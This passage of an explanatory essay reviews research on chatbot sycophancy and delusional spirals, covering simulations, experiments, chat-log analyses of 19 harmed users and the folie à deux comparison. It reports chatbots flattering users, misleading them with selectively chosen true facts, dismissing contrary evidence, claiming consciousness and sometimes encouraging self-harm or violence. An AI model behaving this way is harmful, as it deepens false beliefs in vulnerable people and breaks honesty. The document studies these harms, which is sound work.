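An impartial chatbot would probably lead her to the truth. About 60 of its 100 reports would favour "no" and 40 would favour "yes", and the surplus of 20 would leave her almost certain that the answer is "no". Her chance of ever becoming 99% confident in "yes" would be (2/3)¹², or less than 1%.

### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting and counted how often the user became almost certain of the false answer. At full sycophancy, this happened in about half of the conversations. In the other half, she became just as certain of the right answer. The truth had no influence on either outcome, because every report followed the user's opinion and her first opinion was equally likely to be right or wrong.

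This is hard to fit into the deceiver-target model because the same rule produced both true and false beliefs, depending on which way the user happened to lean early on. A deceiver who wanted Maya to believe in the moon would have done better to argue for it every time.

To separate the effect of flattery from that of other mistakes, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that made up reports without regard to the user's opinion. It caused false certainty too, but generally less often. Random errors tend to cancel each other out, while flattering errors don't because they follow the user's opinion. If every report were a coin toss, Maya's odds would wander up and down, and she would have about a 23% chance of reaching 99% confidence in the wrong answer at some point in 100 rounds.

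### Misleading with true statements

One possible remedy is to restrict the chatbot to real data. In a second version of the model with this restriction, a sycophantic chatbot still chooses which data to report. Naive users fell into false certainty less often with this chatbot than with either of the fabricating ones, but the rate still rose with π. The increase was statistically significant even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic.

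Suppose the chatbot has two genuine records to choose from in each round and always reports one that agrees with Maya if it can. At least one record supports her 64% of the time when she says "yes", which is wrong, and 84% of the time when she says "no". While she is undecided, she gives each answer equally often, and the reports favour the truth as often as an impartial chatbot's would. But once she is more than about 71% sure of the wrong answer, she says "yes" so often that most of the reports she gets favour it. Starting undecided, she would pass that point after getting three more reports for "yes" than for "no", even if every report were true.

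Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a related result about a milder kind of chatbot, which draws an example at random as if the user's stated hypothesis were true, rather than searching for the most supportive one. If Maya is 60% sure of "yes", the example favours "yes" with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Given what she believes, she would expect the same 52% from an honest source, so the mix of examples gives her no reason for suspicion. Her belief rises to 69% with probability 0.52 or falls to 50% with probability 0.48, so on average it stays at 60%.

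In general, let d₀ be what the user already knows, h* the hypothesis she states, and d the example she receives. Then

average of p(h | d₀, d) over h* and d = p(h | d₀)

The average user learns nothing about any hypothesis. An individual user can still become convinced, because a user who keeps stating the same hypothesis keeps getting examples that fit it. The fully sycophantic chatbot of Chandra and colleagues is worse, because on average it pushes people towards whichever answer they already favour. With Maya at 60%, it would raise her average belief to 61.5%.

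### An experiment with number sequences

Batista and Griffiths also tested the idea on 557 people recruited online. They adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960, in which participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to guess the rule behind them. Here the rule was that all three numbers are even. A tempting guess is "even numbers that go up by two". The sequence 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the real rule, so seeing it would not reveal the mistake, but 2-8-14 would show that the guess is too narrow.

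Each participant played three rounds with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In every round they saw a sequence, proposed a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Everyone started with 2-4-6, and the chatbot supplied the later sequences under one of five sets of instructions.

| Instructions to the chatbot | Participants who found the rule |
| --- | --- |
| Show even numbers from a fixed random list | 29.5% |
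| Show sequences that break the participant's rule | 14.1% |
| Praise the participant, with no instruction about sequences | 11.8% |
| Show sequences that fit the participant's rule | 8.4% |
| Run the game, with no further guidance | 5.9% |

Average confidence rose by 9.5 points among people who saw confirming sequences and by 5.4 among those who played with the ordinary chatbot. It fell by 20.6 points among people who saw disconfirming sequences and by 56.8 among those who saw random ones. The gap between the confirming and disconfirming groups was about one standard deviation (d = 1.04), which is large for a psychology experiment. The gap between the ordinary chatbot and random groups was almost twice that (d = 1.92).

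The results for confidence are stronger than those for discovery. The confirming and disconfirming groups did not differ significantly in how often they found the rule (p = .143). People who used the ordinary chatbot did clearly worse on both measures than people who saw random sequences, but more than two-thirds of the random-sequence group never found the rule. Many of them seem to have learned that their guess was wrong without finding the correct rule. That group also had the most missing final ratings, 16.1% against 1.8% in the confirming group, which makes the size of its drop in confidence less certain.

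The group that received praise found the rule about twice as often as the group with the ordinary chatbot. If that difference is real, the choice of examples did more harm than the compliments. One possible explanation, according to the researchers, is that the ordinary chatbot took a stated rule as a request for examples of it, and wasn't trying to please anyone. Such helpfulness could mislead people in the same way as flattery, so a developer who removed only the compliments might leave much of the problem unsolved.

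The puzzle took about five minutes and nobody had anything at stake, so we can't learn much from the experiment about how people come to believe they have a cosmic mission. But it shows that a standard chatbot can make people more confident in a wrong idea in three rounds, without being instructed to.

### Selective truth outside the model

True statements can also mislead people on questions they care about. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot. When the researchers told GPT-4o to argue for the theory, belief in it rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When they also told the model to use only accurate arguments, belief still rose by 4.55 points.

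This limit worked partly because the chatbot did not argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those. When the chatbot did argue for the theory accurately, its effect was about 64% as large as before. Automated fact-checking still rated 5.9% of its claims as plainly false, down from 22.8%, so true statements may not account for the whole increase. But belief also rose by about 5 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims.

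These chatbots were instructed to persuade, so they were ordinary deceivers when the theory was false. The experiment supports one part of Chandra and colleagues' argument, that selected true statements can raise belief in something false. It does not test whether a chatbot that merely follows the user's opinion would have the same effect.

How often chatbots leave out inconvenient facts is a separate question. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations three favourable and three unfavourable facts about a decision, such as buying a financial product. Each model summarised the facts once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution that wanted people to say yes. Across 160 scenarios, the institution's goal hardly changed which facts the models included. Instead, the models tended to put favourable facts earlier and use more favourable wording throughout,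 such as calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900".

On this evidence, the selective chatbot in the simulations omits more than real models do. But the real models were given only six facts to summarise, so including them all was easy. A chatbot discussing a user's new theory has no such list, and it could fail to raise many more objections. The goal in these tests also came from an institution, not from the user's own opinion.

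### Users who know about sycophancy

Chandra and colleagues next modeled an informed user, who has some protection because she knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and how it would choose its replies if it were. She doesn't know π, which is how often the chatbot is sycophantic. At the start she treats every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and during the conversation she estimates π and the answer to her question together.

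Informed users, who knew about sycophancy, fell into false certainty much less often than naive users at every setting. On average they worked out roughly how sycophantic the chatbot was, and if it was very sycophantic, they ignored most of what it said and stayed near 50% confidence. But when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, false certainty was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. From about 60% upwards, false certainty became less common because the sycophancy was easy to spot.

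Maya's case suggests why moderate flattery is harder to detect than constant agreement. Suppose the chatbot is sycophantic in a third of its replies and Maya keeps saying "yes", which is wrong. It confirms her opinion with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/5 = 3/5. An impartial chatbot would confirm her just as often if she were right, so she can't tell the two situations apart by counting confirmations. A chatbot that always agreed would be easier to catch, because even if she were right, an impartial one would confirm her ten times in a row only about 0.6% of the time.

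She could learn more by saying "no" for a while. An impartial chatbot would confirm "no" only 40% of the time if the moon did matter, whereas the partly sycophantic one would confirm it 73% of the time if the moon did not. But as she becomes convinced, she has less and less reason to say "no". *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) proposes a similar check, in which a user who is still undecided starts several separate conversations, leans a different way in each, and sees whether the chatbot's evidence changes to support each view. Brooks's neutral question to Gemini avoided the problem more simply, because it gave the chatbot no opinion to agree with.

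When Chandra and colleagues combined the two protections, false certainty still rose with sycophancy and was significantly above the impartial level from π = 0.2 upward. The truthful chatbot misled informed users more effectively than the fabricating ones did. The researchers suspect a biased selection of real data is harder to detect statistically than invented data.

The remaining risk to an informed user is small, at least with the fabricating chatbot, whose behaviour she understands correctly. By Bayes' rule, a user with correct assumptions can be wrongly 99% sure in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the values of π she considered possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter at scale, and quote Sam Altman, who noted that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. That is a fair reason to take small effects seriously, but a rate among simulated conversations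 can't be converted into a number of real people.

Real users may also get less benefit from a warning. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to side with the user. During the conversation, participants saw either no label or one of three banners. The first said that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

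The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as slightly less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They did not significantly reduce people's belief that they had been in the right (d = −0.08 and −0.09) or make them more willing to repair the conflict. The warnings may still have weakened that belief slightly, since the confidence intervals extend to about −0.2.

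In the model, a user who trusts a source less automatically learns less from it, but the participants' lower trust seems to have had little effect on their conclusions. The warnings also left people feeling just as understood and validated as before. The researchers suggest that sycophancy may influence people partly through those feelings, which the simulated user does not have. However, whether somebody was right in a quarrel is partly a matter of judgment, so warnings could work better for a question with a checkable answer.

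### Where the model stops

In the model, the question exists before the conversation starts, which is the largest difference from the reported cases. Maya's simulated counterpart chooses between two answers that the researchers wrote, while Brooks's theory took shape during the conversation. The model can therefore explain how someone becomes convinced of an idea that has already been proposed, but not how the idea arises or how each new claim leads to the next.

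The model's user is much simpler than a person. She remembers every report, never gets tired, and hears from nobody except the chatbot. Because she can spiral without forgetting or tiring, the model strengthens the case that a spiral does not require foolish or careless thinking, but it doesn't show that real spirals happen this way. In the cases of Ms. A and John Jacquez, sleep loss and illness could also explain why the belief took hold.

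Ghosh and colleagues add some of the missing features in a later model. They represent the user's belief by H, the natural logarithm of her odds, so that H = 0 means undecided. If she has no prior leaning, H changes over time according to

dH/dt = aH − 2r · sinh(H)

The first term is the feedback from the conversation, and the second is her tendency to drift back to being undecided, with r setting its strength. The function sinh(H) is close to H near zero but grows much faster as H moves away from zero. The feedback a is the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes her and how much she enjoys flattery. If a is below 2r, she returns to 50%. Above that threshold, even a slight lean grows until the two terms balance. With r = 0.5 and a = 1.5, for example, she settles at about 84% confidence in one of the two answers. A user who already leans towards the delusion is more likely to end up believing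 it, and strong, genuine evidence from outside can bring her back.

The model multiplies the two numbers, so the feedback disappears if either is zero. A spiral in this model therefore needs both an echoing chatbot and a user who responds to flattery. This requirement fits the idea of a jointly produced belief, but the researchers built it into the equation rather than estimating it from real conversations. They also assumed that an informed user has roughly zero liking for flattery, which makes her almost immune. The simulations by Chandra and colleagues are less reassuring about informed users, and so is the experiment with warning labels.

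Neither model measures how sycophantic real chatbots are. Batista and Griffiths cite tests from 2025 that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of medical and mathematical queries, and agreement with wrong beliefs averaging 63.7% across seven model families. These figures are not direct estimates of π, because they come from single questions and short challenges, and many newer chatbots are less sycophantic. But *DelusionEval* (2026), which tests chatbots on real conversations with many turns, reports that current ones still show behaviours typical of delusional spirals.

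The chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model has no beliefs for the user to change. It matches her latest opinion and carries nothing over to the next round. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) instead treats factual sycophancy as a failure of vigilance, in which a model revises its answer towards the user's claim by more than the evidence justifies. On that account, the user may partly persuade the chatbot, and training it to resist could also make it worse at accepting valid corrections. Chandra and colleagues' simulations also keep π fixed for all 100 rounds, which leaves out chatbot self-influence. Only records of real conversations can show how large that effect is.

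## What chat logs show about influence in each direction

Two studies led by researchers at Stanford University draw on logs of real chatbot conversations from the same 19 people, about 391,000 messages in all. In the first, the researchers counted what users and chatbots wrote. In the second, they estimated how much each side's messages influenced the other's.

### The 19 participants

Moore and colleagues collected 4,761 conversations from people who said that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many belonged to the Human Line Project's support group, and others had already appeared in news stories about chatbots and delusions. Allan Brooks helped connect the researchers with participants. About 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o and 12% with GPT-5.

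One person supplied 31% of the messages in the logs and two people supplied nearly half, while five submitted one conversation each. The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067.

According to the researchers' summaries, the logs begin in many different ways. One chatbot explained some physics incorrectly, and the user concluded from the explanation that they had invented a way to see into the future. Another user asked for mind-blowing insights about reality, and the chatbot made up a "Stillness Wave Theory" that the two then developed together. A third user gave the chatbot a large amount of text about AI consciousness. A screenwriter became attached to a character in their own script and asked the chatbot to play it. In one log, the user doubted the chatbot's claims and cited articles and friends' accounts as evidence against them, but the chatbot dismissed this evidence.

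### What the messages contained

The researchers developed 28 codes, each for one type of message. The codes fall into five groups, which cover sycophancy, romantic or friendly attachment, delusional content, the user's mental health, and thoughts of suicide or violence along with the chatbot's responses to them. The researchers used a language model to score how well each message fitted each code, with the three previous messages as context.

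More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy. Several of the codes for sycophancy do not require the chatbot to be wrong, so this figure does not measure false agreement. One code covers restating the user's point to show understanding, as a good therapist also does, and it applied to 36.3% of chatbot messages. Another code, closer to what happened to Brooks, covers attributing grand significance to the user or to the conversation. It applied to 37.5% of chatbot messages, including one that told a user that such an idea "becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

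The rate of delusions also depends on what counts as one. More than 45% of all messages showed signs of delusion, but this figure includes messages in which users treated the chatbot as a person. By a narrower measure, users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person at some point, and 15 expressed romantic interest in it.

The logs also contain 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm and 82 in which they expressed violent thoughts. One participant died by suicide. After messages expressing suicidal or self-harming thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After messages expressing violent thoughts, they discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3%.

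The March 2026 preprint gave conflicting figures for three of these results. It put sycophancy at both above 70% and above 80%, the number of users who expressed romantic interest at both 15 and 19, and encouragement of violence at both 17% and 33%. The summary that Moore and colleagues published alongside the conference version gives 70%, 15 and 33%.

To check the labels, the researchers took ten messages that the language model had flagged for each code, plus ten random messages per code, and had three people judge each of the 560. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.61 among the people and 0.57 between the model and the people's majority judgment. In the random half of the sample, the model assigned a code to 49 messages, while the majority assigned one to 25. The model therefore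 probably overcounts, perhaps by a factor of two across all codes combined, although the error varies a good deal. The model and the people hardly agreed on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its own abilities (kappa was 0.08). Two researchers read every message flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and they rejected 51 of the 133 that the model had flagged as violent.

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was conscious. These increases may reflect the user's influence, but romantic messages from both sides also cluster in romantic conversations, whoever started them. To find out who influences whom, researchers have to separate the effect of the other party's last message from the effect of everything before it.

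### Four pathways of influence

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) attempt this with the same logs. They test for bidirectional belief amplification, a feedback loop in which each party's endorsement of a false belief makes the other's next endorsement more likely. They use "delusion" for any idea that is implausible relative to shared reality, whatever the psychiatric state of the person who expresses it.

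Their model has four pathways, which the example of Maya and her bread can illustrate.

- The chatbot influences the user. It names the "lunar fermentation effect", and Maya then writes about it as an established fact.
- The user influences the chatbot. Maya declares that the moon controls her dough, and the chatbot's next reply agrees.
- The user influences herself. Having said it once, Maya is more likely to say it again.
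- The chatbot influences itself. Having called her idea a discovery, it goes on calling it one.

For each pathway, the model keeps a running total, z, of the influence that earlier messages still have. A message that endorses a delusion adds 1 to the total, and the total shrinks by a fixed proportion at every turn:

new z = e^(−λ) · (old z + number of new endorsing messages)

Here λ sets how fast the influence fades. The half-life, ln(2)/λ, is the number of turns it takes for half of it to disappear, counting only turns by the party being influenced. The chance that the user's next message endorses a delusion then follows from

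log-odds = α + β₁ · z(chatbot → user) + β₂ · z(user → user)

where α is that user's baseline and each β is the strength of a pathway. An equation of the same form applies to the chatbot's next message. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The baselines and strengths vary from person to person, but each pathway has a single rate of fading for all 19 people. Every total goes back to zero when a new conversation starts, so anything that ChatGPT's memory carried over counts as part of the baseline.

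The researchers compared this model with a one-way version without the chatbot's effect on the user. In that version, users' delusions persist by themselves and the chatbot only echoes them. Adding a pathway never makes a model's fit worse, so they used a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the fit improved more than chance would explain. The two-way model fitted substantially better. But with this many messages, even a weak dependence could pass the test, so the size of the estimates matters more than the test result.

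### How long each side's influence lasts

The user's influence on the chatbot had an estimated strength of 5.68 and a half-life of 0.46 turns. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker, at 1.25, but lasted longer, with a half-life of 0.81 turns. The formula applies one step of fading before the first reply, so even that reply reflects less than the full strength. At these half-lives, 22% of the user's influence and 42% of the chatbot's remain after each turn. The table traces the effect of a single endorsing message.

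| Turn after the message | User's effect on the chatbot (log-odds) | Chatbot's effect on the user (log-odds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1.26 (odds × 3.5) | 0.53 (odds × 1.7) |
| Second | 0.28 (odds × 1.3) | 0.23 (odds × 1.3) |
| Third | 0.06 (odds × 1.06) | 0.10 (odds × 1.10) |
| Fourth | 0.01 (odds × 1.01) | 0.04 (odds × 1.04) |

The two effects are equal when

5.68 · 2^(−n/0.46) = 1.25 · 2^(−n/0.81)

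which gives n ≈ 2.3, so the chatbot's influence is the larger one from the third turn onwards.

By then, however, both effects are very small. Summed over all later turns, one message from the user still affects the chatbot more (1.62) than one message from the chatbot affects the user (0.92). Mehta and colleagues describe the chatbot's influence as "longer-lasting", which here means a few turns, not days.

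Influence can still build up if endorsements come often enough. If a chatbot endorsed a delusion in every reply, its influence on the user would level off at 0.92 in log-odds. That would raise a user's chance of endorsing the delusion in the next message from 10% to about 22%, and the user's own earlier statements would add to that.

Averaged over the real conversations, the chatbots' influence on the users was 0.38 and the users' influence on the chatbots was 0.24. For single messages, the users' influence was larger. The most likely reason for the reversal is that the chatbots endorsed delusions more often or in closer succession. But the margins of error overlap, so it is unclear from the logs which average influence was larger.

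### The chatbot's influence on itself

The clearest result is about chatbots' influence on themselves. For each pathway, the table shows the average influence, the share of messages in which it raised the odds of a delusion by at least 65%, and how many messages a raised level tended to last.

| Pathway | Average push, with 95% interval | Messages with odds raised by at least 65% | Persistence in messages |
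| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.09 (0.77 to 1.40) | 47.1% | 17 |
| User on themselves | 0.39 (0.24 to 0.63) | 28.3% | 10 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.38 (0.21 to 0.48) | 30.3% | 9 |
| User on chatbot | 0.24 (0.11 to 0.48) | 12.5% | 4 |

The interval for the chatbot's influence on itself does not overlap any of the others. In about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, this influence alone raised the odds of a delusion more than sevenfold, while the users' influence on themselves did so in only 2.8% of theirs. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps turning after a user sets it going.

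Accounts that blame agreement alone leave out the chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already said. A chatbot that only matched the user's latest opinion, like the one in Chandra and colleagues' simulations, would drop a theory as soon as the user stopped expressing it. Suppose Maya loses interest in the moon and asks for help with a flour order. A chatbot that only agreed with her would help with the order, but one that also stayed consistent with itself might remind her to schedule the delivery for the full moon, which would give her a reason to take up the theory again. Developers could train away the tendency to agree and still be left with the tendency to stay consistent. Some of them are working to make models more consistent, with good reason, since a chatbot that didn't take its own earlier advice into account would be of little use.

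Self-influence also makes it harder to see the chatbot as a deceiver. The four pathways describe how endorsements follow one another, and none of them requires a party that knows the truth and hides it. Jared Moore, who worked on both studies, makes a similar point in Stanford University's *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’*. He attributes the spirals less to "the evil AI" than to a miscalibrated social calculus built into the models.

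Some of the influence that the model attributes to the chatbot's past messages may still come from the user. A message such as "write the next chapter" endorses nothing and adds nothing to the user's running total, but it asks the chatbot for more of the same. The next delusional reply then looks as if it followed from the chatbot's earlier ones. Stored memories, the running topic and any standing instructions from the user could have the same effect, because they also stay constant from one reply to the next. The chatbots' previous messages predict well what they wrote next, but part of that apparent influence may come from user requests that the coding missed.

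### How users describe their own part

Interviews can show what the codes leave out, such as what people wanted from the conversation. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who believe they went through such an episode. Participants often began with practical tasks, such as creative work, and gradually moved to emotional support, role-play or intensive collaboration. In a recurring pattern, user and chatbot worked together on a complicated subject while the chatbot offered strong validation, so some users came to treat it as an "intellectual authority".

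In quotations on the study's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, participants trace the cause to both the chatbot and the user. One accused the chatbot of "planting seeds of grandiosity". Another said that it plays on what a person strives for most, "which is discovery and visibility and validation". In the second account, the person already wanted to discover something, and the chatbot's praise strengthened that wish.

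Participants also rejected the concerns of family members and others around them, as Brooks and John Jacquez did. Some contacted outsiders or tried to patent what they had made with the chatbot. One person was still using chatbots because they felt too productive with them to stop, and another asked a chatbot to help analyse the spiral.

The statistical model assumes that every endorsement by a chatbot has the same effect, but the interviews give a reason to doubt this. Someone who regards the chatbot as an authority will probably be influenced more by a compliment than someone who regards it as a toy, and each compliment may also raise the chatbot's standing with that person. This effect could grow for weeks without showing up in a half-life of less than one turn.

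But Yang's team recruited from an online community where people discuss these experiences, so the participants' accounts may have influenced one another. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes each. The study is still under way and had 15 participants by April 2026.

### How the sample affects the results

The support group found its members in ways that favour severe cases in which people blame the chatbot. According to WAER (2026), the group's founder, Etienne Brisson, began by searching Reddit for similar stories. He wrote to about 25 people in the first week, and about ten replied, reporting six deaths or hospitalisations. Peoria Public Radio (2026) reports that a man called James, now a moderator alongside Brooks, got in touch after a newspaper article about Brooks mentioned the group. People who recognise themselves in Brooks's story probably used a chatbot that behaved like his.

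The sample therefore has few, if any, people whose chatbot talked them out of a strange idea, and few whose chatbot had little effect on their delusions. Including more of both groups would probably have lowered the estimate of the chatbot's influence on users. The estimates describe conversations that went badly wrong, so they cannot show how often a chatbot's endorsement leads to such conversations. Mehta and colleagues accept that their findings hold only for this dataset.

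### Whether the delusions would have developed anyway

Chatbots, like the radios and televisions in older delusions, may supply at most the content of a delusion that the user's illness would have produced anyway. The psychologist Carolina Estevez, quoted in *AI-induced psychosis* (Basile, 2026), compares chatbots to a Rorschach inkblot, in which what people see "says more about you than the shape itself". She adds that a vulnerable person can be pulled deeper into their own story. Psychiatrists also know that contradicting a patient's delusion seldom helps, so a chatbot that disagreed might have changed nothing. Ms. A's second episode, which arose largely without encouragement, also fits this view.

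The one-way model is a formal version of the deception account, and it fits the logs less well than the two-way model. But better prediction does not prove causation. Mehta and colleagues use Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger. One series of events "Granger-causes" a second if its past improves a forecast of the second beyond what the second's own past provides. Barometer readings can pass this test for storms because a falling reading improves the forecast, but holding the needle still would not prevent a storm.

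Errors in the labels make this problem worse. When the model marked a user's message as delusional, the majority of human raters agreed only 67% of the time, compared with 75% for chatbot messages. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis treats every label as correct. Suppose a man believes throughout a conversation that somebody is following him. He says so in some messages, but in others he only types "what next?", which no rater would mark as delusional. The chatbot's long replies restate his belief every time. When he next states it himself, the chatbot's last reply will have predicted this better than his own "what next?" did, even if the reply had no effect on him. A chatbot that merely echoed him could then appear to lead him. The labelling model also saw the three preceding messages, so a delusional reply from the chatbot might have caused it to label the user's ambiguous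 answer as delusional too.

The two-way model could beat the one-way model even if the chatbots had no influence, though they may have had some. Hand-checked labels for a few complete conversations and a record of what the user asked for in each message would help show whether they did.

The labels also can't separate what a person believes from how firmly they believe it. A user who switches from writing about messages from the radio to writing about messages from the chatbot has a new delusion but gets the same label. A chatbot that keeps bringing up a theory may make a user write about it more without making them any surer of it. Mehta and colleagues suggest that chatbots may turn a harmless odd belief into a clinical problem by increasing both preoccupation and conviction. Repeated messages about a theory are some evidence of preoccupation, but measuring conviction would require another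 method, such as asking users how sure they are.

Even if chatbots shape only the content of delusions, that can matter a great deal. Stein-Erik Soelberg's family alleges that ChatGPT told him his mother was part of the plot against him. If it did, and the idea was not his own, then changing the content of his delusion was enough to put her in danger, however ill he already was.

Hamilton Morrin takes a more moderate position in the Lancet Psychiatry, writing that chatbots might validate or amplify delusional content, "particularly in users already vulnerable to psychosis", according to Slashdot's *New Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking*. Testing this requires comparing vulnerable users with people who are not vulnerable, but all 19 participants in the Stanford studies had reported harm.

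Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) make such a comparison in *AI Psychosis*, though only with simulated users. They selected 1,166 Reddit users who had posted at least 100 times in communities about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices. They also selected 18,596 users with otherwise similar language and activity who had never posted about mental health. For each simulated user, a small language model read five of a real person's posts and imitated that person for 34 turns of conversation with GPT-5 or one of two smaller models. A classifier then scored how closely each message resembled posts from the communities used to select the first group.

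The scores rose during the conversations for simulated users based on the first group, and stayed level or fell for those based on the second. When the researchers adjusted the chatbot's replies according to the user's current score, the rise became much smaller. The second result bears more directly on the rival view, because in that test the researchers changed the chatbot's behaviour and the simulated user's language changed with it.

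But a simulated user is a language model that continues a transcript, so it may pick up themes from the chatbot more easily than a person would. The classifier also learned from communities about depersonalisation (a feeling of being detached from oneself) and excessive daydreaming. A simulated user could therefore score higher by writing more about feeling unreal, without coming to believe anything false. The experiment makes the moderate position more plausible, but does not show that the same thing happens in people.

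An experiment designed to make real people delusional would be unethical, as Mehta and colleagues point out. Researchers could still learn a lot by studying people whose chatbot changed for reasons unrelated to their state of mind, as happened when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. If users' delusional messages fell soon afterwards, and had not already been falling, that would strongly suggest the chatbot had made a difference. The 19 logs include conversations with both models, but Moore and colleagues did not have enough data to say whether the two differed.

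## Shared delusion and distributed cognition as alternative accounts

The chat logs are consistent with influence in both directions, but half-lives and odds don't explain what it would mean for a person and a chatbot to hold a false belief together. Folie à deux is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share, and researchers now apply it to chatbots. Some philosophers propose instead that a person's thinking can extend into nearby tools and people, so a delusion might too.

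### Folie à deux

The French physicians Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret described folie à deux ("madness of two") in 1877. The pairs they described had lived close together for a long time and had little contact with anyone else. One person was ill and created the delusion, while the other was more passive, resisted for a while and then gave in. The delusion also had to be fairly believable and touch on something both people hoped for or feared, such as an inheritance that relatives were supposedly keeping from them. Nielsen and Osler (2026) note in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that the physicians attributed "insanity" to the person who induced the delusion but only "absurdity" to the one who took it on.

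Even in this early account, influence ran both ways. Lasègue and Falret noticed that the second person, while giving in, also corrected the story and made it more coherent, until both people told it in almost the same words.

Later psychiatrists distinguished four forms of shared delusion, which the American psychiatrist Alexander Gralnick set out in a 1942 review of 103 cases from the English-language literature.

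| Form | How two people come to share the delusion | After separation | Sender and receiver? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imposed | An ill person passes it to someone who was not psychotic | The second person often gives it up | Yes |
| Simultaneous | Two predisposed people develop it at about the same time | Separation alone is unlikely to cure either | No |
| Communicated | The second person adopts it after long resistance | The second person keeps it | Yes |
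| Induced | Someone who already has a psychosis takes on another patient's delusions | The earlier psychosis remains | Yes, for the added delusions |

The imposed form of shared delusion is the closest to the deceiver-target model, although the person who passes on the delusion believes it and so is not lying. In the simultaneous form, neither person gives the other a finished delusion.

Separation was the classic treatment for the imposed form, and it also served as a test of who had the delusion first. If two sisters spend a month apart and only one stops believing that the neighbours are poisoning the well, she probably got the belief from the other. But separation doesn't always work as a treatment, and the second person may need care for an illness of their own. Nielsen and Osler add that the DSM-5 and the World Health Organization's ICD-11 no longer list folie à deux as a separate diagnosis.

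### The comparison with chatbots

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, *Nature Mental Health*, March 2026) is the main attempt to apply this idea to chatbots. It describes a feedback loop that starts when a user tells a chatbot about a worry or a hope and the chatbot validates it. The user takes the reply for the independent opinion of somebody knowledgeable and kind, and states the belief more firmly. The chatbot's next reply adapts to that message. Dohnány and colleagues call this process bidirectional belief amplification, a name Mehta and colleagues later used for the loop they tested in chat logs.

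People with psychosis may be especially vulnerable to this loop. They tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, so a single reassuring reply may sway them more. As a user withdraws from other people, fewer are left to object to the belief. In a 2025 preprint, Dohnány and colleagues call the result an "echo chamber of one". They argue that studying the person or the chatbot alone would not reveal this risk, because neither would produce it without the other.

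To illustrate the loop, they had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini talk to each other for ten turns about a worrying event at work. One copy played a user whose level of paranoia varied between conversations. The other played a chatbot with one of six characters, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked open questions. Over 300 simulated conversations, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other.

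The simulation supports only part of the theory. The researchers assigned the chatbot's character in advance, to imitate what a long conversation might produce, so the experiment can't show that an ordinary chatbot would develop that character by itself. The simulated user was also a language model. The researchers acknowledge that this limits what the results show about people, but two of them have seen similar patterns in British clinics among patients with emerging psychosis or mania.

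How well the comparison fits depends on the definition of folie à deux. Dohnány and colleagues define it as two individuals who "share and mutually reinforce the same delusion", which matches a feedback loop. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes one person transmitting a delusion to another, which is the imposed form. Applying that definition to chatbots would reintroduce the sender and receiver that the feedback loop was supposed to replace.

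None of the four forms fits Allan Brooks's case well. Neither he nor ChatGPT had a theory at the beginning, so neither could impose one on the other. The simultaneous form has no sender, but it assumes two people who are each likely to become ill. Brooks's theory grew because he and ChatGPT kept building on each other's contributions. John Jacquez's case looks more like the induced form. He already had a psychotic disorder and a cosmology, and the chatbot's "Amari" became a new part of that cosmology.

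### Who recovers after separation

Nielsen and Osler object that the comparison treats the chatbot as the inducer, although a chatbot can't be insane, and that the user's condition may go well beyond "absurdity". They conclude that folie à deux may be only a figure of speech here. (Osler has an account of her own to defend.)

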